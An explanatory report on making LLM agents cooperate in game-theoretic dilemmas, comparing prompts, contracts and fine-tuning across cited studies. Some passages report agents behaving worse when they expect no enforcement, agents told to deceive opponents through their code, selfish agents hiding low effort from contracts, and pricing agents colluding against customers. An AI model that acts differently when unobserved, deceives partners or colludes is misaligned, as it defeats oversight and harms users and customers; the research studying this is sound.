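An agent that follows this instruction plays tit for tat. Over six rounds, a partner that always defects earns 10 points instead of 30, and the agent earns 5 instead of 0. The instruction also gives a selfish partner a reason to cooperate, if the partner understands it. As in the earlier six-round example, the partner does best to defect only in the last round, which leaves the agent with 15.

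Against a partner that defects regardless, the condition cuts the total from 30 points to 15, so a developer who cares only about the total should add it only if it might change the partner's behaviour. The condition also makes mistakes more harmful. If one of two such agents defects by accident, they take turns retaliating, and a second accident can leave both defecting. The agent can limit the damage by forgiving some defections at random. A selfish partner that defects once gains 2 points, then loses 3 in the next round unless the agent forgives it. In a long game, defecting therefore loses the partner points on average as long as the agent forgives fewer than a third of defections. The condition doesn't help in a single meeting, where there is no earlier move to react to.

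Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner offer some evidence that an agent can be considerate and still defend itself. Their agents, all running on the model Kimi-K2, wrote programs to play ten-round games and rewrote them after reading their opponents' previous programs. Agents told to maximise their own payoff without deceiving or exploiting anyone wrote mostly defensive programs and lost only a moderate number of points to selfish and deceptive agents. Since these agents put no weight on the opponent's payoff, the result is weak evidence of how an agent that weighted it unconditionally would fare.

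Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also calculated which types would spread if successful ones became more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, either the non-exploiting agents or the deceptive ones could take over, depending on the starting mix. In a second game, where players collect coins on a grid and can take each other's, the selfish agents always took over.

### A shared fishery

In a larger group, an agent that retaliates against overfishing by taking more fish itself hurts everyone, including those that did not overfish. In the fishing simulation of Huang and colleagues, the fish left each month double, up to the lake's limit of 100 tons, so the five agents can together take 50 tons a month, or 600 over a full run of 12 months. Fishing ends if the stock falls below 5 tons. In half of the runs, the stock grew by a randomly chosen factor of 1.5 or 2.5 instead of 2.

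The 900 runs covered five models, three contract conditions, both kinds of regrowth and six settings labelled p0 to p5, with five runs of each combination. The number in each label is almost certainly the number of prosocial agents, since each group has five agents and each agent has either the selfish or the prosocial prompt.

Going from p0 to p5 raised the group's catch by about 120 tons (95% margin ±41). It also kept the lake productive for 4.2 months longer and reduced the share of catches above the sustainable threshold by 31 percentage points. The equality score for catches rose slightly, by 0.06.

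These figures compare a group of selfish agents with a group of prosocial ones, so they don't show how a single selfish agent affects four prosocial ones. Huang and colleagues warn that one defector can cause a collapse, and that its gains outpace the others' when nobody else is exploiting the stock, but they don't quantify either claim.

The rules of the lake show how both could happen. Suppose the four prosocial agents take 10 tons each and the selfish one takes 60. The lake is empty after one month, and the group has caught 100 tons instead of the 600 it would have caught over the year if every agent had taken 10 tons a month. The selfish agent also ends up with less, 60 tons instead of 120.

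A patient selfish agent could do much better by taking 46 tons every month. If the others cut their catches to 1 ton each, the minimum the simulation allows, the lake recovers fully each month. Over the year, the selfish agent catches 552 tons and each of the others catches 12. Under the prosocial prompt, the four other agents aim only for the largest group catch. The group still catches its 600 tons, so the prompt gives them no reason to resist. A developer who monitored only the total would miss the unequal split.

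*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) varied agents' power instead of their goals. Four agents drew money from a shared pool that doubled each round up to a limit. When they had equal power, they kept the pool near its limit. The more power one agent had over the others, the earlier and more often the pool collapsed. This suggests that one member can undermine a group that would otherwise sustain itself, though the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a selfish prompt.

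Groups of people often deal with overuse by punishing the individual responsible. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, built this into a simulation in which each agent can inspect a randomly chosen peer and give up some of its own payoff to penalise that peer for taking too much. When the researchers removed punishment in a test with ten agents that followed fixed rules instead of running on language models, cooperation declined.

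Random inspection needs fairly heavy penalties to deter violations. Even if all ten agents inspect a random peer every round and punish every violation they find, an offender has a 35% chance of not being inspected, so the penalty must be more than 1.5 times what the offender gains. A weight on others' payoffs alone doesn't motivate an agent to punish, because punishing lowers both the punisher's payoff and the offender's. The agent also has to count the benefit of better behaviour in later rounds, or have a separate instruction to punish.

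### When a contract cannot cover everything

Agents can also protect themselves with contracts that fine or reward particular actions. Huang and colleagues argue that contracts alone are not enough, because their terms cannot cover every relevant circumstance.

Suppose a contract in the reference prisoner's dilemma fines defectors 3 points. Selfish agents then cooperate, since defecting gains them only 2 points against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. But suppose a fault in the logs makes defection look the same as cooperation in one game out of ten. In those games, the contract has to fine both actions or neither. Either way, defecting on a cooperator still earns 2 points more than cooperating, so selfish agents defect. Their combined earnings fall from 6 points to 2, even if nobody pays a fine, which is an average loss of 0.4 points per game across all games. Two agents with weights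 above 0.4 avoid this loss because they would cooperate without the fine.

The general argument runs as follows.

1. A contract has to treat circumstances alike if its terms cannot tell them apart.
2. Under every contract the parties could write, there are some circumstances in which no outcome with the highest total is a Nash equilibrium for selfish agents.
3. In those circumstances selfish agents fall short of the highest total, and in all others they can at best match it. Their average is therefore below the best possible average.
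4. If agents put enough weight on the total, an outcome with the highest total is an equilibrium in every circumstance, so they can avoid the loss.

The proof depends almost entirely on Step 2, which is an assumption about every contract under consideration. Given this assumption, the theorem follows in a few lines. Huang and colleagues show that the assumption holds in some plausible cases, such as when defection leaves the same evidence as cooperation, or when the largest possible penalty is smaller than the gain from defecting. They accept that it fails if a contract can cover everything or attach unlimited payments to the right outcome, but they consider such contracts unrealistic. Economists disagree about how much incomplete contracts matter, and Huang and colleagues cite an argument by Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole that parties can sometimes do without describing the circumstances if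 they can forecast their payoffs and commit not to renegotiate. The theorem is therefore best read as applying to settings where contracts have this kind of gap, and a developer has to check whether their own setting is one of them.

Step 4 also requires that the agents can observe which circumstance they are in, since concern for others doesn't help them predict how fast the fish will grow back next month. They must also all have the same λ, which is the most important assumption in a mixed group. If only one of the two agents in the example is prosocial, it earns nothing whenever the logs fail, while its partner earns 5. The total is 1 point below the best possible instead of 4 points below, but the prosocial agent bears the whole loss. Huang and colleagues also prove that in a strict dilemma every agent earns more when all cooperate than in any selfish equilibrium. This result gives a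 group a reason to adopt prosocial prompts together, but it doesn't guarantee that an agent adopting one alone will benefit.

### The measured effects of contracts and prompts

In the fishing simulation, agents could negotiate a contract and adopt it by majority vote. Some groups knew that nobody would enforce the contract, while for others a separate model turned it into a program that enforced it. Unenforced contracts raised the group's catch by about 32 tons with steady regrowth and 30 with random regrowth, roughly a quarter of the effect of changing all five prompts. Enforced contracts lowered the catch by 28 tons with steady regrowth and made no clear difference with random regrowth.

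The enforced contracts did badly because the agents wrote poor ones. They set limits far below what the lake could sustain, and they renegotiated in only 12% of the rounds in which a contract was provably inefficient. A competent designer could have written a limit of 10 tons each. The comparison therefore shows that prompts did better than the contracts these models wrote, which is a weaker claim than the theorem's. The results also don't support Huang and colleagues' statement that contracts get worse when regrowth is random, since the unenforced contracts helped about as much with random regrowth as without it.

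The results differ in the one-round games. The table shows the percentage of games that reached the highest possible total, averaged over five models, in the version where each player also chooses a hidden level of effort.

| Game and prompt | No contract | Unenforced contract | Enforced contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, selfish | 0 | 10 | 39 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, no stated objective | 9 | 89 | 87 |
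| Prisoner's dilemma, prosocial | 99.5 | 100 | 99.9 |
| Stag hunt, selfish | 15 | 17 | 32 |
| Stag hunt, no stated objective | 28 | 94 | 82 |
| Stag hunt, prosocial | 100 | 99.5 | 98 |

When agents had no stated objective, an unenforced contract did almost as well as a prosocial prompt. Part of the contract's effect may also have come from prompting, because the message that presented it told the agent to "Honor your commitment and follow the agreed terms." The selfish prompt largely cancelled the effect of that instruction.

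Enforcing contracts made selfish agents cooperate in 82% of prisoner's dilemmas and 98% of stag hunts, but they often put in little effort, which the contracts couldn't detect. The percentages in the table exaggerate the resulting loss because they count outcomes just below the highest total payoff as failures. If a contract rules out defection in the four-action prisoner's dilemma described earlier, then in the best equilibrium for selfish agents, one works hard and the other slacks, and their total is only one point below the highest possible. Selfish agents with enforced contracts earned 63% as much as prosocial agents without contracts in the prisoner's dilemma, and 87% as much in the stag hunt.

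A developer can change the prompts of only the agents they control, but an enforced contract also binds selfish agents run by other people.

### Uncertainty about the other agent's altruism

An agent usually doesn't know how much weight its partner gives to the agent's payoff. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (Hashidate, 2026) analyses this mathematically for a one-round prisoner's dilemma in which each player knows only its own weight. All that a player needs to know about its partner is the probability q that the partner will cooperate. In the reference game, a player should cooperate if its weight is above (1 + q)/5.

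Suppose 80% of agents put a weight of 0.3 on other agents' payoffs, the rest are selfish, and everyone knows this. An agent with a weight of 0.3 does best to cooperate only if q, the share of all agents that cooperate, is below one half. If every agent with that weight cooperated, q would be 0.8 and each of them would prefer to defect. In equilibrium only half of all agents cooperate, and adding more agents with a weight of 0.3 wouldn't change that.

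The result changes if mutual cooperation pays 4 instead of 3 and mutual defection pays 2 instead of 1. The required weight is then (2 − q)/5, so an agent with a weight of 0.3 should cooperate only if q is above one half. If 80% of the agents are prosocial, those agents can all cooperate, but they can also all defect because each expects the others to. If only 40% are prosocial, cooperation cannot last.

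The two games differ in whether a player gains more by defecting on a cooperator or on a defector. Hashidate proves that, when players share the same beliefs about how altruistic others are, a game has a single symmetric equilibrium if the gain is larger against a cooperator, but can have several if it is larger against a defector. Some of the bad equilibria are easy to escape. In one of Hashidate's examples, everyone defects if all are certain that everyone else will. But by his formula, a shared belief that 10% will cooperate is enough to give 14% a reason to cooperate, and that share would keep growing if beliefs followed behaviour.

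Hashidate also considers players who distrust their estimates and lean towards pessimism. In the second game, an agent with a weight of 0.3 that estimates q at 60% but acts as if it were 45% will defect. He concludes that doubt can undo cooperation. By his formula for the required weight, however, pessimism makes an agent more willing to cooperate in the reference game, because a lower q reduces the weight it needs.

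A weight above 0.4 makes an agent cooperate in both games whatever it believes. A developer can therefore avoid the problem of beliefs by choosing a high weight, but a high weight also exposes the agent to exploitation. Nobody has established whether language models form and use beliefs as this theory requires.

### Inspecting another agent's prompt

If agents could see one another's instructions, they could give weight only to the payoffs of partners that would do the same for them. Huang and colleagues suggest that an agent might check another's source code for prosociality before working with it, and they think a line in a system prompt could be easy to verify.

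Language models can often predict from a program's code whether it will cooperate, which gives some reason for optimism about selfish agents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked models whether each of 239 programs would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and 84% of the time after the researchers replaced every meaningful name in the code with a random string. Even selfish agents with this ability can cooperate in a single meeting, by submitting programs that cooperate only with programs that would cooperate in return. But a program that cooperates with a constant cooperator may still defect against others or retaliate badly, so the test covers only part of what an agent needs to know.

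A prompt is weaker evidence than a program because it doesn't determine what the agent does. In the shared-information experiment by Yadav and colleagues, groups running on Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better than groups on o3 with the same prompt. Someone who inspected only the prompts could not have told these groups apart. An inspector also needs to know which model the agent runs on, whether the prompt shown is the one in use, and whether later messages override it.

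The way a prompt or program looks can also mislead. Some of Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's agents were instructed to deceive opponents through how their code was presented or how it worked. The agents tried this but gained little.

Observed behaviour is better evidence, but agents may behave differently when they expect checks. In a small test on Grok 4.1 Fast, Huang and colleagues changed only whether the prompt said that a contract would be enforced. When the prompt said there would be no enforcement, violations rose from 4% to 27% in one-round games and from 51% to 85% in the fishery. A partner should therefore give most weight to choices the agent made when it had no reason to expect a check, and should limit its own risk until it has seen such choices.

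### What the agent's user gives up

When an agent gives up points to benefit others, its user bears the loss. Suppose an agent that always cooperates plays the reference prisoner's dilemma once with each of many partners, some of which always cooperate and some always defect. The table shows the user's average points per game and the average a selfish agent would have earned with the same partners.

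| Partners that defect | Prosocial agent | Selfish agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 5 |
| 25% | 2.25 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 3 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 2 |

The user would always earn more with a selfish agent, and the difference is largest when every partner cooperates. But if every user chose a selfish agent, each would earn only 1 point. A user with a prosocial agent earns more than that as long as fewer than two-thirds of partners defect. A user could therefore reasonably agree to a prosocial prompt as part of an arrangement that most others also keep, and refuse if few others keep it.

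Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner object to simply training agents to be prosocial, because an agent acts for a particular person or organisation. They argue that a negotiating agent shouldn't split the difference when a better deal is available, and that a customer-service agent shouldn't bend the returns policy for a persistent caller. They think cooperation between self-interested parties has to come from incentives that benefit both. This is persuasive when an agent would otherwise give away something its user never agreed to give. The argument is weaker in a strict dilemma with gaps in the contract, where all the users might prefer that their agents cooperate but no available incentive makes selfish agents do so.

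The user's permission should therefore cover both the weight the agent gives to others' payoffs and the most it may lose by doing so. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, the prompt could tell the agent to stop weighing a partner's points once its own score over the last ten rounds falls 3 points below what it would have earned from mutual defection. If the partner defects from the start, the agent stops after three rounds. If the partner cooperates, the agent stays above the mutual-defection score and never reaches the limit. Counting only recent rounds prevents a partner from cooperating long enough to build up the agent's margin and then defecting until it is gone. The agent should also report to its user how many points it gave up and to whom, because a low score alone doesn't show whether the agent was generous or played badly.

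## Choosing between a prompt, changed payoffs and training

A prompt telling an agent to weigh others' payoffs is quick to write, but the agent may not follow it, and a developer cannot put it into anyone else's agent. One alternative is to train the model to act on the objective. Another is to change the payoffs the agents actually receive, so that even a selfish agent does better by cooperating.

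### Fine-tuning compared with a description in the prompt

Lu and colleagues tried both prompting and training on GPT-4o, using three games in which one player moves first. In the sequential prisoner's dilemma, the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. In the trust game, the first player can invest, and the second then shares the proceeds or keeps them. Their ultimatum game allows only an equal or an unequal offer, and rejecting the unequal one leaves both players with very little. Each game had six sets of payoffs, and the model played each of the 18 versions 50 times, choosing for both roles.

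The original prompt told GPT-4o to choose whatever it thought would maximise its points. The researchers replaced that line with either a self-interested or a moral description. The self-interested one included "Your goal is to earn as many points as possible for yourself." The moral one, based on *homo moralis*, asked the model to balance its own points against what would happen if the other player acted the same way.

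The researchers wrote 400 worked training examples for each type of agent, all sequential prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs. Each example gave the choices that maximised the agent's utility function and the reasoning behind them. The self-interested agent's function counted only its own expected payoff, and the moral agent's was the *homo moralis* formula with κ = 0.5. In 320 of the 400 examples, the right answer differed from what other types, such as an altruist, would choose, to make the model less likely to learn the wrong objective. The researchers then fine-tuned one copy of GPT-4o on each set.

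The table shows how the second player behaved, with a perfectly selfish player for comparison.

| Version of GPT-4o | Cooperates with a cooperator | Cooperates with a defector | Shares in the trust game | Accepts an unequal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 98% | 2% | 95% | 92% |
| Self-interested prompt | 100% | 34% | 97% | 95% |
| Moral prompt | 99% | 0% | 99% | 52% |
| Self-interested training | 0% | 0% | 55% | 56% |
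| Moral training | 89% | 6% | 88% | 49% |
| A perfectly selfish player | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The self-interested prompt clearly failed. Training corrected the second player's moves in the prisoner's dilemma, the game used in the training examples, but worked less well in the other two games. In the trust game, the self-interested model shared more than half the time, although keeping the proceeds always earned it more points. It also always rejected an unequal split that would have given it 15 points, even though rejecting gave it only 10.

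The moral model responded to payoffs, but not precisely. In one dilemma, cooperating with a cooperator gave each player 45 points, while defecting gave 90 to the defector and 10 to the cooperator. Defecting gave the agent more and produced a larger total, and the model cooperated only 32% of the time. When mutual cooperation paid 55 each, the model always cooperated, even though the formula still favours defection there. Averaged over both roles, cooperating as second player raises the payoff from both acting alike by 5 points, but lowers the agent's own expected payoff by 5.8 points if a third of first players cooperate, the share assumed in the training examples.

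Lu and colleagues also fitted κ to all three games. The moral model's κ was 0.41 (target 0.5), and the self-interested model's was 0.17 (target 0). Untrained GPT-4o's was 0.05, so training moved the self-interested model's κ further from its target.

This experiment doesn't settle whether training works better than an explicit formula in a prompt, because the prompts stated no utility function or weights. They also limited answers to 20 characters, so GPT-4o couldn't write out a calculation. The training examples for the moral model did include a prompt with the weighted formula. To compare the two approaches, the experiment would have needed to test untrained GPT-4o with that same prompt and room to calculate. A reasoning model might do well, since o3-mini and o4-mini played almost exactly like the selfish player in the table with the original prompt and no extra training.

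### Testing the trained models on other tasks

Lu and colleagues next had pairs of identical models set prices for competing products over 300 rounds, with three runs for each prompt. The researchers used one prompt to stress long-run profit and another to point out that undercutting a rival wins sales. In a single round, selfish sellers would charge 1.47, while a monopolist controlling both products would charge 1.93.

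| Model | Average price, long-run profit prompt | Average price, undercutting prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained GPT-4o | 1.84 | 1.53 |
| Self-interested training | 1.73 | 1.48 |
| Moral training | 1.64 | 1.44 |

The formula for Kantian preferences suggests that a seller following it should charge more than a selfish one, because when both sellers charge the same price, each earns the most at 1.93. The researchers nevertheless consider the moral model's low prices consistent with Kantian preferences. Those prices are good for customers, whom the formula ignores, but they are not evidence that the model carried its objective over to a new task. Switching prompts also changed each model's price by 0.20 to 0.31, at least as much as either kind of training did.

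A second test involved self-driving cars that must sacrifice either their passengers or a larger number of pedestrians. On a scale from 0 to 100, the moral model's willingness to buy a car that saves the most lives was 66 with a family member on board and 67 with a coworker. Untrained GPT-4o scored 66 and 71, so moral training made little difference. The self-interested model's scores changed more, to 20 and 88.

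Training also changed behaviour unrelated to the games. The score on a test of resistance to prompts designed to get around safety rules rose from 0.22 to 0.84. This change is welcome, but a developer who trains a model on payoffs should also check for unwelcome side effects.

### Training with a moral reward

An earlier experiment, *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024), used rewards instead of worked examples. It applied reinforcement learning to Gemma2-2b, a small open model, in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 4 and the other got nothing. One version of the model was rewarded with its own points, and a second with both players' total, which is equivalent to w = 0.5. A third was trained on a norm and lost 3 points of reward whenever it defected against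 a partner that had just cooperated.

Every version had the same prompt, which asked for the action that would achieve "the highest possible score in points". Against tit for tat, the version rewarded with its own points learned to defect, while the version rewarded with both players' combined points learned to cooperate. The difference came entirely from the reward, so no one could have predicted it from the prompt alone. The researchers also trained some models with a selfish reward for the first half of training and a moral reward for the second. In later tests, these models played much like those given the moral reward throughout.

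The trained models then played four other games, with new names for the actions. The version trained on the total cooperated almost every time in all four. Cooperating worked well in chicken but badly in a game where both players had to defect to get the highest total. The model had apparently learned to cooperate rather than to maximise the total, since both lead to the same moves in the prisoner's dilemma used for training.

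The norm transferred better. The model trained on it almost never defected against a cooperator in any of the games. It is also easier to apply, because an agent needs to know only its partner's last move, whereas calculating the total requires both players' payoffs. But the training also attached meanings to the two action names it used. When Tennant and colleagues swapped the names, the models' behaviour changed. The models also tended to repeat their learned pattern in response to unrelated prompts that used those names but gave no payoffs.

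A later paper, *MoralReason* (2025), questions how far the result generalises, arguing that the training and test games were too similar to prove that a moral principle had transferred. It trains the model's reasoning as well as its final choice. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) addresses the failure of ordinary reinforcement learning to account for a partner that is also learning. It adapts the Advantage Alignment algorithm to train language models in multi-step social dilemmas. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) reports that training improved agents' ability to infer hidden roles and predict others' decisions, but that its effects on social behaviour depended on the reward.

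A developer who wants to train a model to weigh other agents' payoffs should therefore include games in which the objective sometimes requires defection. Suitable games include a stag hunt in which a lone switch to stag lowers the total payoff, and a prisoner's dilemma in which a lone defector gains more than the other player loses. The developer should keep some of these games out of the training set for testing.

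### Making cooperation pay for a selfish agent

Suppose the two players in the reference prisoner's dilemma sign a contract under which each gives the other 2.5 points if the other cooperates. The payoffs are then the same as when players exchange half of all earnings, as described earlier, so cooperation is dominant even for selfish players. The contract requires a record of moves, while the exchange requires a record of earnings. The transfer must be larger than the most a player can gain by defecting, which is 2 points here. The designer can set it without knowing how much cooperation helps the other player, which they would need to know to choose a weight for a prompt.

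*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared payments with three other ways to make cooperation worthwhile. It used a prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, a trust game and a traveller's dilemma, in which each player gains by naming a slightly lower price than the other. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. All the agents had instructions to maximise their own points.

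Under repetition, agents kept playing the same partner, with an 80% chance of another round after each one. Under reputation, they changed partners every round but could see how each new partner had behaved. Under mediation, they could let a third party choose their moves according to a published plan. Under contracts, they agreed on payments that depended on their moves. The agents themselves proposed and voted on the mediators and contracts.

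In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switched to the models that earned more.

| Arrangement | Average score | After users switched |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including the records of partners' past partners | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | Not calculated |
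| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four arrangements can support cooperation between selfish players, so the large differences reflect how well the models used them. Reputation did badly because the models didn't reward good behaviour. They cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record. The ranking of repetition and mediation is less certain because the margins around their scores overlap.

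Contracts also affected how much each model earned. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged a payoff of 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated without payments, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56. A developer who lets an agent negotiate payments should check that the agent isn't giving away too much. These contracts could cover every move, so they avoided the gaps that limited the contracts in Huang and colleagues' experiments.

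Changing the payoffs doesn't remove the need for a prompt. A payment affects a language model's choice only if the model has information about the payment and acts to earn it. In Yadav and colleagues' simulated company, for example, a bonus for sharing increased o3's output, but the o3 agents still left many requests unanswered.

### When payments are impossible or too expensive

Payments don't work if the benefit cannot be passed on. Tewolde and colleagues give the example of an item with sentimental value, which is worth less to anyone else. An agent may also lack the money or authority to pay. One player generally can't solve the problem alone by promising payments, either. Tewolde and colleagues cite a proof by Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie that such one-sided promises do not produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. In the experiment, a contract took effect only if every player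 accepted it.

Even a workable contract can cost more than it brings in. If a point in the reference game is worth a cent, moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation gains the pair 4 cents. A contract that costs 5 cents to record and enforce would leave them worse off.

A mediator can help when players cannot pay each other. Suppose it will cooperate for both players if both delegate to it, and defect for a player who delegates alone. If the other player delegates, delegating too earns 3 points and defecting independently earns 1. If the other player doesn't delegate, delegating has the same result as defecting, so a selfish player never does worse by delegating than by defecting. But both players must understand the offer and trust the mediator to follow it. GPT-4o, which often failed to delegate, scored only 0.24 under mediation.

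### How the three methods compare

| | Prompt | Changed payoffs | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Can state any weight, but the agent may act on a different one | Sets exact payoffs, but the agent must still pursue them | Approximate, and may not carry over to new games |
| Cost | Little to write, but needs testing | Monitoring, enforcement and sometimes negotiation for each interaction | Examples or rewards, training runs and wider testing |
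| Persistence | Lasts until someone changes the prompt, and needs retesting with each new model | Lasts as long as someone enforces it, even if the models change | Stays when the prompt changes, but is lost when the developer switches to another model |
| Inspection | Anyone with access can read the objective, but not confirm that the agent follows it | Parties can read the terms and audit the payments | Only behavioural tests show what the model learned |
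| Needed in advance | Everyone's payoffs, or a way to estimate them | The gain from defecting, and a reliable record of moves or earnings | Training games that resemble the agent's real task, with known payoffs or a clear norm |

Nobody can remove a model's training by editing a line of text, as they could with a prompt, but the prompt's wording still affects how a trained model behaves. Lu and colleagues report that cues about the agent's identity made little difference, yet their self-interested model shared in 55% of trust games with those cues and 9% without them. A developer who trains a model still has to test it with the prompt it will use.

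### Which method to use

In a simulation with known payoffs, the developer should start with a prompt that states the formula and the weight. They can test several weights in a day, and nobody loses real money if the agent misapplies one. If the fitted weight misses the target because the model makes arithmetic mistakes, a program can calculate the scores. If the arithmetic is right but the agent departs from the formula, trying another model is cheaper than training one. Training makes more sense if the simulation must use a particular small model for a very large number of runs. Changing the payoffs is free in a simulation, but it suits a study of incentives better than a study of concern for others.

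When one operator owns a whole team of agents and keeps everything they earn, the natural objective is the team's total payoff. The prompt should state that goal and add explicit rules for routine help, such as answering requests for information. If agents still don't help each other enough, the operator can try awarding bonus points with no cash value, since real payments between the agents would only move the operator's money between accounts. Training is worth considering if the team is large, the task is stable and prompts have failed in tests. If the agents serve different clients, however, the operator shouldn't treat the clients' money as a common pool. The operator also has to decide whether to count outsiders' payoffs, because a team of pricing agents can raise its own total by colluding against customers, a risk Tewolde and colleagues also warn about.

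When the agents have different owners, the developer should start by changing the payoffs, because prompts and training work only if every owner is willing to use them. A contract is the best first choice if the parties can observe each other's moves, make payments and enforce the terms. If they cannot pay each other but trust a third party, they can use a mediator.

If neither is available, repeated dealings with the same partner may be enough. Suppose a partner in the reference prisoner's dilemma permanently stops cooperating after one defection. A selfish agent that defects gains 2 points now and loses 2 in every later round, so cooperating earns at least as many points on average if each round has at least a 50% chance of being followed by another. Reputation is a weaker option on current evidence, and an agent that relies on it may need explicit instructions to cooperate with partners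 that have a good record.

A prosocial prompt is still useful in situations the contract doesn't cover, if the user has agreed to it and it limits the agent's losses. When the agent meets a stranger only once, with no contract or mediator, the prompt is the only one of these tools the developer can put in place alone. The user should then expect a selfish partner to take advantage of the agent.
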